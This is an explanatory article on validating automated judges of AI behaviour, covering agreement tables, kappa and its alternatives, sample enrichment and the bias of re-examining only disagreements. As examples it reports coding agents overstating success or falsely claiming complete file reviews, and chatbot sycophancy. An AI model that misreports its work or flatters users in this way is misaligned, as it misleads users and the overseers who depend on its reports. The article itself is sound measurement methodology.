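# Validating classifiers of AI model behaviour with agreement statistics and disagreement-enriched samples

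## What has to be shown before a classifier of model behaviour can be trusted

A classifier of model behaviour is an automated procedure that labels an AI system's output as showing or not showing some behaviour, such as deception, flattery or refusal. In recent work the classifier is usually a language model, called a judge or a grader, that receives the output along with a rubric (written criteria for the label). Developers use classifiers to compare models before release, to monitor them afterwards, and to publish figures on how often a behaviour occurs. Researchers validate a classifier by comparing its labels with reference labels that people have given to the same outputs, though the reference labels can be wrong too.

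### Two examples

Coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands for a developer, usually end a task with a report on what they did, which may claim too much. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to fix missing-table errors in a database. It added initialisation code and reported that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded any chunk of SQL that began with a comment, and all of them did. The researchers sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, and found that 69.3% overstated success, as this one did. Their classifier, FaithDetector, takes the report and the log of the agent's work up to that point, picks out the checkable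 claims, compares them with the log, and marks them faithful or unfaithful.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the facts warrant, leaves no such log to check. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them when it has heard only one side. For the study, Anthropic ran an automatic grader over roughly 38,000 conversations in which people sought personal advice from its chatbot, Claude. The grader assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. It marked 9% of the conversations as sycophantic, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Two careful readers may well disagree about how much pushback a reply should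 contain, because that is a matter of judgment.

There are too many conversations for people to read themselves. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. At one minute per conversation, reading them all once would take some 21,700 hours, or about eleven years of full-time work. A smaller sample would not be enough for rare behaviours. According to OpenAI's public summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), even this approach cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Privacy is the other obstacle. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes studies in which Claude answered fixed questions about some 250,000 conversations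 for each of three outside research groups, and neither the researchers nor Anthropic's own staff saw the conversations.

### The two-by-two table

When people and a classifier have labelled the same sample of outputs, the results fit into a table with four cells. The table below is one of six in *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write programs that search source code for defects. Each table covers 100 items. Claude Opus 5 acted as judge. Three people labelled every item independently and without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their majority label became the reference label.

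| | Reference label positive | Reference label negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier marks positive | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Classifier marks negative | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

If the reference labels are right, five quantities follow.

- Prevalence is the share of items that truly show the behaviour: 23 of 100, or 23%.
- The flag rate is the share of items that the classifier marks positive, rightly or wrongly: 24 of 100, or 24%.
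- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly positive items that the classifier marks positive: 21 of 23, or 91.3%.
- Specificity is the share of truly negative items that the classifier marks negative: 74 of 77, or 96.1%.
- Precision is the share of items marked positive that are truly positive: 21 of 24, or 87.5%.

Flag rate times precision equals prevalence times sensitivity, because both products give the share of items that are correctly flagged (the top left cell, here 21%). The flag rate therefore equals prevalence only when precision equals sensitivity. In this table the flag rate is close to prevalence because the two misses offset most of the three false alarms.

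A classifier's precision and sensitivity can also be far apart. The judge in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) decides whether a proposed way of reconciling two conflicting code edits is acceptable. Against human labels on 292 cases, it had 100% precision and 64.6% sensitivity, so it never accepted a bad resolution but rejected more than a third of the good ones. At those rates, a system that truly resolves 60% of conflicts would score about 39%. A reader who saw only the precision could not tell that the score was too low. The paper therefore treats the resolution rates measured by the judge as lower bounds.

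### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of items on which the classifier and the reference label agree, 95% in the table above. It is misleading when the behaviour is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate but has zero sensitivity. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar case, in which two graders pass every submission. They agree 100% of the time, but this doesn't show that either can tell a defect from a success.

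Choosing a classifier by its accuracy can mean choosing the one that misses more of the cases it is meant to find. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models can replace people in checking BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. A panel of language models agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, compared with 86.9% for a single human judge. But the panel found only 11% of the faulty pairs, while the single judge found 47%. About 95% of the pairs are sound, so a checker that approved every pair would have scored about as well as the panel.

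*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports a similar imbalance among 14 language models that checked whether labels were valid. The models unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid labels, but they unanimously rejected 2% of the invalid ones and unanimously accepted 26% of them.

### Three questions behind one score

Validation results are often reported as a single number, which may be used to answer three separate questions. Can people apply the behaviour's definition consistently? Does the classifier reproduce their labels? Does its output give the right rate in traffic, meaning all the conversations or agent sessions that a claim is meant to cover?

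Consistent classification depends first on the definition, and studies define what looks like the same behaviour differently. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, counts a final report as unsupported only when the records contradict it. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond what the records establish. If an agent ran two tests and then reported that its code handles every possible input, the report would probably count as unsupported only under Yang and colleagues' definition.

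*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a measured rate can depend on whether silence about skipped work counts as overclaiming. The study asked agents to review sets of files and logged whether each agent had read at least one line of every file. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent had skipped at least one file. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those 774 runs. Including the runs where it did not mention the gap raises the figure to 80.4%. Both figures come from the same runs and labels, so classifier error does not explain the difference.

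A written rule settles which figure a study means, but researchers still have to measure whether people can follow the rule, by having two or more of them label the same items separately. *CheckerBench* reports agreement among its three annotators separately from agreement between judge and humans, both as a form of kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement expected by chance. Yang and colleagues provide less evidence on this point. Two authors independently sorted the disputed claims into types, with an average kappa of 0.757. But one author assigned the faithful-or-unfaithful labels used to test FaithDetector, and another verified them. A verifier will probably accept some labels that they would not have chosen on their own.

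The two-by-two table shows whether the classifier reproduces the human labels, but only if it covers the label used to calculate the published figure. Many judges combine several smaller decisions into one verdict. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that most of the smaller decisions can be right while their combination is wrong, and it therefore uses human checks of the final labels. A summary score can also hide which kind of error is more common. FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06% on 419 reports. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, and macro-F1 averages it over the positive and negative classes, so the score does not show whether the detector tends to miss false claims or to raise false alarms. Close agreement is also weak evidence when the reference labels are unreliable. Jarmak warns that if experts cannot apply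 a rubric consistently, a model that reproduces one expert's decisions may only be learning an unstable convention.

Even when people agree and the classifier closely matches their labels, its estimate of the rate in traffic can be badly wrong. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table above, a classifier run on 100,000 outputs, 1% of which show the behaviour, would catch 913 of the 1,000 real cases and wrongly flag about 3,860 of the other 99,000 outputs. It would flag 4.8% of all outputs, nearly five times the true rate, and its precision would fall from 87.5% to 19%. This assumes that the classifier wrongly flags ordinary outputs as often as it did the negatives in the sample. Most traffic is easy to classify, so the real result would probably be better, but measuring how much better requires labels from traffic. An inaccurate classifier can also give the right rate, because false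 positives and missed cases can cancel out. At 1% prevalence, a classifier that flags 1% of outputs and is wrong about every one of them still gives exactly the right rate.

Evaluators can correct a flag rate if they have good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which is the approach of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Williams and colleagues report their graders' uncorrected output and caution that the graders, though validated, may be imperfect. Anthropic's 9% is the share of conversations that its grader flagged. Staff revised the grader's prompts and checked a small subset of verdicts by hand, using conversations that users had submitted as feedback and given permission to review. Those conversations may well be unusual, so the checks are weak evidence about the rest. In its guidance to outside researchers, Anthropic also warns that a model will find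 a problem in every conversation if the rubric requires it to name one, and that the results will overstate how often things go wrong unless the model can also answer that nothing was notable.

### The validation sample and the traffic

The validation sample is the set of outputs that people label, and it may differ greatly from the traffic the classifier will run on. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 coding-agent reports. Williams and colleagues tracked a related behaviour in ChatGPT, in which the model claims to have completed a task or answered a question when it hasn't. Their grader flagged this in 259.1 of every 100,000 turns by GPT-5.4, or about 0.26%. The two figures are compatible because the first comes from human labels of whole reports on long programming tasks, while the second is a flag rate for single chat replies and excludes OpenAI's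 coding product. But a team that validated a classifier on the coding reports and then ran it on the chat replies would be moving from a population where more than a third of items are positive to one where perhaps 1 in 400 is.

A random sample of traffic contains few positives when the behaviour is rare. At 259 cases per 100,000 turns, a sample of 300 would contain 0.8 cases on average and none about 46% of the time. Jarmak calculates that even if 2% of items had clear defects, a random sample of 100 would contain about two of them, and missing one would shift the estimated sensitivity by 50 percentage points. Evaluators therefore enrich the sample, for instance with outputs that two classifiers label differently. Their selection determines the share of positives in the enriched sample, so the accuracy, precision and flag rate measured there apply only to that sample until someone reweights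 them to the mix found in traffic.

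## Making the reference labels

Every quantity in the two-by-two table depends on the reference labels. To make them, a team writes a rubric and trains people to apply it. At least two people then label the same outputs independently, without seeing the classifier's labels. The team measures how often they agree, resolves their disagreements, and tests the classifier on outputs that nobody used to tune its prompt.

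### The rubric and the labellers

A rubric has to settle borderline cases before labelling starts. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested how 17 language models handle impossible programming requests, such as one to use a software package that does not exist. Some responses warned that the package might not exist but still supplied code for it. One labeller might reasonably call that a refusal and another a hallucination (the paper's term for code that rests on something nonexistent or impossible). The rubric counts such responses, which made up 19% of the total, as hallucinations. The team noticed another gap only after running their judge, which often recorded a refusal when a model used up its output limit and gave no answer. They added a fixed rule for these cases, which covered 33 responses.

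Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured how much a clearer rubric can help. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per task. Thirteen language models and the three authors labelled the texts from the same instructions. For one task, whether a text concerns an adversary's domestic politics, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three authors rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Several models' agreement with the authors reached 0.54 to 0.64, but two small models did worse under the longer instructions. This was a single task, and the same people relabelled the same texts, so familiarity may explain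 some of the gain.

Higher agreement doesn't always mean better labels. If the rubric tells labellers to mark every unclear case negative, they will agree more often, but Nakamura and colleagues point out that the labels may no longer match the concept the study set out to measure.

Labellers usually train by practising on a small set of outputs and discussing their differences. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately skipped this step because the models would not have had access to anything the labellers worked out in discussion. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. A team validating a classifier can train its labellers and still make a fair comparison if it writes every decision from training into the rubric and gives the classifier the same text. Otherwise, the team will count the classifier wrong for breaking rules that the classifier never received.

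The choice of labellers matters too. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 online participants, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one task. These participants consistently agreed with the three researchers less than recent language models did.

### Labelling independently and blind

A labeller who has seen the classifier's output may accept it in doubtful cases, just as the verifier in Yang et al.'s study may have accepted a colleague's labels. This raises measured agreement without improving the classifier.

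Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. They studied how 14 models respond when a user disputes an answer, and used a language model judge to label 32,340 responses. The judge recorded what happened to the original claim, whose authority the reply relied on, how the reply handled the disagreement socially, and what evidence it offered. One expert labelled 320 of the responses. A second expert labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's or the judge's labels.

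It probably also helps not to tell labellers why an item is in the sample. A labeller who knows that two classifiers disagreed about every item may look harder for the behaviour than someone reading ordinary traffic.

### What human agreement limits

The two experts in Alnasser and colleagues had an average kappa of 0.58 with each other. The judge had a kappa of 0.67 with the first expert, so it agreed with that expert more closely than the second expert did. The samples differ in size, and chance may explain part of the gap, but a classifier can agree with a person more closely than another person does.

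Suppose each labeller is right on 90% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent. Two labellers will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A perfect classifier would agree with either of them on 90%, and with the majority vote of three such labellers on about 97%. The accuracy of the reference labels limits the agreement that a perfect classifier can reach. Agreement between labellers is only indirect evidence of that accuracy, because labellers who misread the rubric in the same way can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong.

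Jarmak's warning about unstable conventions still applies when human agreement is very low. Across the 14 tasks in Nakamura and colleagues, alpha ranged from 0.869 for negative campaigning to −0.022 for emotive rhetoric, which is slightly below chance.

A judge may be less reliable than a person even when it agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other. For one question, Alnasser and colleagues asked whether the model had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. Kappa was 0.52 between judge and expert and 0.54 between the two experts, and the researchers suggest that the fine distinctions were hard for everyone. But when both experts had chosen the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, which disagreement between the experts can't explain. When the researchers merged the four labels into "kept" and "dropped", the judge matched the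 experts' shared answer 85.2% of the time. Whenever two people have labelled the same items, evaluators can check the classifier against the labels they agree on. This separates the classifier's errors from the labellers' better than an overall score does.

### Testing whether a model can stand in for a labeller

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test for replacing a human labeller with a language model. The test needs at least three human labellers and 50 to 100 randomly sampled items, but no set of correct answers.

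The test leaves out one person at a time. On each item, it compares the model with the left-out person by how many of the remaining people each agrees with. Call the share of items on which the model does at least as well ρ_f, and the share on which the person does at least as well ρ_h. Ties count towards both. The model beats that person if a paired t-test supports the claim that

ρ_f > ρ_h − ε,

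where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper than a person. The researcher repeats this for every labeller, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of them. With three labellers it has to beat two.

Calderon's team applied the test to six language models on ten datasets. The closed models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, did better than the open ones and passed the test on eight datasets.

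The allowance lets a model pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, which can be a serious problem for rare behaviours. Suppose three labellers agree on all of 100 items and mark five positive. A classifier that never flags anything ties with each labeller on the 95 negatives and loses on the five positives, so ρ_f is 0.95 and ρ_h is 1. With ε at 0.1, it still beats all three labellers (p is about 0.01 in each test) and passes. A team studying a rare behaviour would need Calderon and colleagues' modification for unbalanced labels, or something similar.

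### Contested items and the majority vote

Teams with several labellers per item usually take the majority vote as the reference label. An item that all five labellers call sycophantic then gets the same label as an item that only three of them call sycophantic, so missing the contested item counts as much against the classifier as missing the unanimous one.

The vote can also depend on who took part. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) show that if even one label rests on a single vote, dropping labellers at random can flip it, and this can change the ranking of the compared systems when their scores are close. Their alternative method estimates how each labeller tends to err, and gives each item a probability for every possible label instead of a single label. It still assumes that every item has one correct label.

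In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that each item has one correct answer. They distinguish a forced choice, in which the labeller picks one answer, from a response set, in which the labeller marks every answer that seems reasonable. Suppose that people and an LLM judge both think a comment could reasonably be called toxic or not toxic. If people tend to answer "no" in such cases and the judge tends to answer "yes", their forced choices will disagree even though they see the comment the same way. They prove that forced choices cannot in general recover the response sets, even if labellers make no mistakes, unless the task has an answer for every possible set. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling labellers to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

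Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five language models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The existing human ratings were forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many people who answered "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge that best matched the majority vote, was also the best at reproducing people's decisions on which comments to suppress. If 30% would have, it reproduced 55% of those decisions, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. The paper's claim that the usual method can select a judge that performs 34% worse comes from this comparison, so it depends on the assumed 30%. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models and reports a loss of up to 31%, though the typical loss may be much smaller.

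In the first version's simulations, the decision to allow or suppress an item based on a single rating differed from the whole rater population's decision on 30% of items. In the same simulations, moving from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. One rating per item on a task with a complete set of answers also worked about as well as three ratings on a task without a complete set.

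Nakamura and colleagues tested whether language models differ from people mainly on contested texts. They set aside one of the three human labellers, called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, and compared each model with the labeller set aside. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched that labeller on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the seven with lower agreement, they matched on 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed more among themselves on texts that the labellers disagreed on. Their average disagreement, measured from 0 when all models agree to 0.5 when they divide evenly, rose from 0.075 to 0.250 in the higher-agreement tasks and from 0.085 to 0.239 in the lower-agreement ones.

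The differences between models and people were only partly concentrated on texts that people disagreed about. In the more reliable tasks, two people disagreed on about 13% of texts on average, and by a rough calculation about 30% of the differences fell on those texts. The remaining 70% fell on texts that the other two people had labelled alike. Many of these probably reflect an unusual label from the person set aside, who by the same arithmetic would differ from the other two on about 7% of the texts they agreed on. The models differed from that person on 11% of those texts.

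Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels should not automatically take precedence when a model disagrees with them. Their results support this for contested texts, but can't show whether a contested text is ambiguous or just difficult, because people and models might both struggle with a text that has one right answer. The difference matters because an expert can settle a difficult item, while an ambiguous one needs a clearer rubric or its own label.

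If ambiguous items remain after the rubric is final, evaluators can report a range for the rate. Nakamura and colleagues count all ambiguous items as negative to get the lower bound and as positive to get the upper bound. With 50 clear positives and 100 ambiguous items among 1,000 outputs, the rate lies between 5% and 15% if the labels on the clear items are right. A majority vote would give a single figure within that range.

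### Re-examining only the disagreements

When two labellers disagree on an item that has a right answer, a third person can adjudicate, preferably without seeing the classifier's label. Re-examining only the items on which the team's labels differ from the classifier's makes the classifier look better than it is, even if the adjudicator never makes a mistake. Medical laboratories call this practice discrepant analysis.

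Take 1,000 items with yes-or-no labels:

| | Items | Human label after review | Human and classifier then agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 890 | Right | Yes |
| Both wrong | 40 | Still wrong | Yes |
| Only the human wrong | 10 | Corrected | Yes |
| Only the classifier wrong | 60 | Right | No |

The classifier is right on 900 of the 1,000 items, so its true accuracy is 90%. Before the review, it agrees with the human labels on 930 items. The adjudicator looks at the 70 disagreements and corrects the ten human errors, which raises agreement to 940 items, or 94%. Nobody reviews the 40 items that the classifier and the human labeller both got wrong, so these still count as correct.

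For a rare behaviour, the effect on sensitivity can be much larger. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 items truly show the behaviour, that all 40 shared errors are missed cases, and that the classifier alone misses ten more. The classifier has caught 50 of the 100 cases, so its true sensitivity is 50%. After the review, the reference labels contain only 60 positives, so the classifier's measured sensitivity is 83%.

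It is reasonable to review the items on which the human and the classifier disagree, because human labels contain errors and a classifier that avoids them is marked wrong. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* simulates this with human and machine labellers whose errors are independent. The machine looked worse than it was when compared with the uncorrected human labels, and better than it was after only the disagreements were corrected. In the example above, the uncorrected 93% was already too high, because the human and the classifier shared 40 errors and the human made only ten alone. Whether the initial estimate is too high or too low therefore depends on whether people and the classifier fail on the same items. If they often do, as the results on contested texts suggest they might, the review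 can move the estimate further from the truth.

Two medical studies show why rechecking only the disagreements is attractive and how to limit the harm it does. *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* compared image-analysis software with technologists who read the same culture plates. Supervisors or laboratory directors reviewed the images on which the two differed. The review usefully found some plates where the technologist had missed a colony, but it could not reveal colonies that both had missed. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, retesting the discordant samples raised the measured sensitivity for one of two bacteria from 91% to 100%, and specificity from 96% to 100%. The paper reports both sets of figures, so readers can see how much the retesting changed them.

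Other laboratories investigate the discrepancies but do not change the performance figures, as in the *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports that a third test, run on 86 discordant results, agreed with the new test in 55 cases and with the established one in 31. The researchers did not reclassify any result, explaining that the third test could not establish which result was correct because it covered only the discordant specimens and has limitations of its own.

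The code-hallucination benchmark by Dasu and colleagues is a recent example of this practice in AI evaluation. The researchers labelled 138 responses as hallucinations, refusals or correct answers without seeing the judge's output. They then re-examined every response on which they and the judge differed, and compared the judge with the revised labels. Agreement was 94%, with a kappa of 0.91. These figures may be somewhat too high, because reviewing only the disagreements can raise agreement but can't lower it. They may still be close to the truth, since the review may well have improved the labels. Each impossible request also came with a note explaining why nobody could fulfil it, which should have limited the errors that the researchers and the judge shared.

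A team that wants to correct its labels can avoid the bias by also re-examining a random sample of the items on which human and classifier agree. In the worked example, a sample of 200 of the 930 agreed items would contain about nine shared errors, which implies about 40 among all the agreed items. Accounting for these brings the estimate back from 94% to about 90%, with a margin of error of 2 to 3 percentage points. The adjudicator should receive the agreed and disputed items mixed together, without knowing which is which.

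### Keeping a held-out set

Developers usually improve a classifier by running it on labelled outputs, studying its mistakes and rewriting the prompt. Its score on those outputs then overstates how well it will do on new ones. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 91% on average by luck alone. Real prompts tend to fail on the same items, which would normally reduce this inflation but not eliminate it.

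Developers can avoid testing a classifier on the outputs used to tune it by setting some labelled outputs aside at the start and running the finished classifier on them once. If the developer revises the prompt again after seeing the result, those outputs have become part of the tuning set, and the next test needs new ones. If the rubric changes, the outputs need to be relabelled, because labels made under the old rules no longer measure what the classifier is supposed to detect. It is therefore cheaper to finish revising the rubric on a pilot sample before paying people to label the held-out set.

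## Measuring agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people each mark 10% of a set of outputs as deceptive, and their labels are statistically independent. They will agree that about 81% of the outputs are not deceptive and about 1% are, so their labels will match on about 82% of the outputs by chance. Chance-corrected coefficients measure how far the observed agreement exceeds a baseline of this kind. Several are in common use, and they can give very different values for the same labels when the behaviour is rare.

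### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen, an American psychologist, introduced kappa in 1960. Call the observed agreement Po and the agreement expected by chance Pe. Two labellers improve on chance by Po − Pe, and the largest improvement they could make is 1 − Pe. Kappa is the share of that possible improvement they achieve:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level and negative when it is below chance. Cohen calculated Pe, the agreement expected by chance, from each labeller's share of positive labels. If one labeller marks a share *a* of the items positive and the other marks a share *b*, Pe is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

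Here are two samples of 100 items with the same raw agreement. The counts for the rare behaviour come from Jarmak.

| | Rare behaviour | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both labellers negative | 85 | 45 |
| Both labellers positive | 5 | 45 |
| Only labeller A positive | 5 | 5 |
| Only labeller B positive | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

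The labellers disagree on ten items in each sample. In the balanced sample they also agree on 45 positives, which would rarely happen if their labels were unrelated. In the rare sample they agree on only five positives, and most of their agreement is on negatives, where they would often have matched by chance.

If one labeller gives every item the same label and the other does not, kappa is exactly 0 however high the raw agreement is. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses language models to track AI harms in social media comments, reports kappas of 0.000 for this reason. If both labellers give every item the same label, Pe is 1 and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) still reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed about all 14 models. Perfect agreement makes kappa either 1 or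 undefined, so the software or the researchers probably set it to zero by convention.

### Other definitions of chance

Scott's pi, from 1955, uses the same formula as kappa but assumes that both labellers share one underlying rate of positive labels, which it estimates by averaging their two rates. If that average is *p*, the expected agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Pi equals kappa in both samples above because the labellers mark the same number of positives. The two coefficients differ when one labeller flags more than the other. Suppose a classifier flags 30 of 100 outputs and a person flags ten, all of them among the classifier's 30. Kappa is 0.41 and pi is 0.38. Kappa is higher because it uses each labeller's own flag rate to calculate chance agreement, which gives a lower figure than the average rate does when the two rates differ.

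Cohen's version therefore suits a comparison between two particular labellers, such as a classifier and an expert, while Scott's version suits labellers who are meant to be interchangeable, such as two people from the same trained team.

Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to three or more labels per item. It computes observed agreement as the share of labeller pairs that agree, so an item that two of three people mark positive counts as one-third agreement. Different people can label different items, but every item needs the same number of labels.

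Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It is more flexible because it allows missing labels, any number of labellers and ordered categories. With two labellers and complete yes-or-no labels, alpha is Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size. In this case, using alpha instead of kappa would hardly reduce sensitivity to prevalence, since alpha is 0.447 on the rare sample and kappa is 0.444. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of an online community of AI agents, nevertheless suggests alpha as a check that is less sensitive to prevalence. The appendix to *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of legal document recommendations, correctly notes that both alpha and kappa fall when one category dominates.

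A simpler approach sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. With two categories, the coefficient is 2Po − 1, or 0.80 for both samples. Its names include the G-index and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, recommend it as one option when some categories are rare. They point out that the baseline is easy to interpret because it is the lowest probability of agreement in their model, which assumes that every rater has the same error rates.

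The most popular alternative in recent AI papers is AC1, which Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derived from a model of guessing. Labellers either know the right label or guess, and two labels can match by chance only if at least one labeller guessed. A guess is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it matches the other label half the time. Nobody can observe how often labellers guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels split, as 4*p*(1 − *p*). This is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when nearly every label is the same. Half of it is the expected agreement:

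Pe = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

In the rare sample *p* is 0.1, so Pe is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88, twice the value of kappa.

| Coefficient | Basis for chance agreement | Rare behaviour | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each labeller's own rates | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Scott's pi | The labellers' average rates | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Average rates, corrected for sample size | 0.45 | 0.80 |
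| PABAK | Equal chances for every category | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Estimated share of guesses | 0.88 | 0.80 |

For ordered ratings, such as a severity score from 1 to 5, weighted kappa and AC2 (AC1's counterpart) give partial credit for near misses.

### How kappa depends on prevalence

The rows below compare a hypothetical classifier, which has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, with reference labels that are always right. Only the share of outputs that show the behaviour changes from row to row.

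| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Precision | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.0% | 97.8% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 97.2% | 83.3% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 31.3% | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 4.3% | 0.08 | 0.98 |

Among 100,000 outputs at a prevalence of 0.1%, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flags 1,998 others. Kappa is close to zero because almost every flag is wrong. AC1 is close to 1 because the classifier and the reference labels match on nearly all the negatives.

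The *CheckerBench* judge from the first section would also have a lower kappa at a lower prevalence. The paper's table gives a kappa of 0.86 at a prevalence of 23%, but with the same sensitivity and specificity, kappa would be about 0.30 at 1%. A kappa measured in one population therefore doesn't apply to another, and choosing contested items for the sample changes it further.

Erdmann and colleagues calculate how much prevalence, specificity and sensitivity each affect kappa when positives are rare. If two labellers each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, kappa is 0.14 when 1% of items are positive. Near that point, a one-percentage-point increase in prevalence raises kappa by about 0.12, while the same increase in specificity raises it by 0.03 and in sensitivity by only 0.003. A team using kappa to track improvements at such low prevalence would barely notice if its labellers started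 finding many more of the real cases.

### Paradox or accurate report?

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox. They also objected that kappa can rise when two labellers differ in how often they mark positives, as in the comparison with Scott's pi above. In a companion paper they proposed measuring agreement on positives and negatives separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared positives divided by the total number of positive labels both labellers gave. In the rare sample, positive agreement is 10 out of 20, or 50%, and negative agreement is 170 out of 180, or 94%, which helps explain the low kappa.

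Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) showed how PABAK and kappa are related. Their prevalence index, PI, is the difference between the shares of items that both labellers mark positive and that both mark negative. Their bias index, BI, is the difference between the labellers' rates of positive labels. Then

κ = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

In the rare sample, PI has an absolute value of 0.8 and BI is 0, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.44. The whole gap between PABAK and kappa comes from the imbalance between positives and negatives. The formula doesn't show which figure a team should care about.

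Gwet argues that kappa is wrong in such cases. In his example, two raters classify 125 people and agree that 118 belong in the common category. One rater puts two of the other seven in the rare category, and the other rater puts the remaining five there. Raw agreement is 94.4% and AC1 is 0.94, but kappa is −0.02 and Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers difficult to justify. However, the raters did not agree on any member of the rare category, so a value near zero seems about right for a reader who wants to know whether they can recognise it.

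Gwet also tested the coefficients in simulations where 95% of people belonged to one category and each rater guessed 5% of the time. On average, kappa fell 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it. But the true reliability comes from Gwet's own model, in which raters are always right unless they guess and every guess is a coin flip. Classifiers often make systematic errors instead. For example, a judge that misreads a rubric may miss the same kind of case every time.

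In the extreme case, a classifier that never flags anything has a kappa of 0, an AC1 of 0.99 and a PABAK of 0.98 at 1% prevalence. The classifier in the prevalence table catches 90% of cases, but its AC1 at the same prevalence is 0.98. A team choosing between the two on AC1 would narrowly prefer the one that detects nothing. This is a serious objection to using AC1 alone to validate a detector of rare behaviour.

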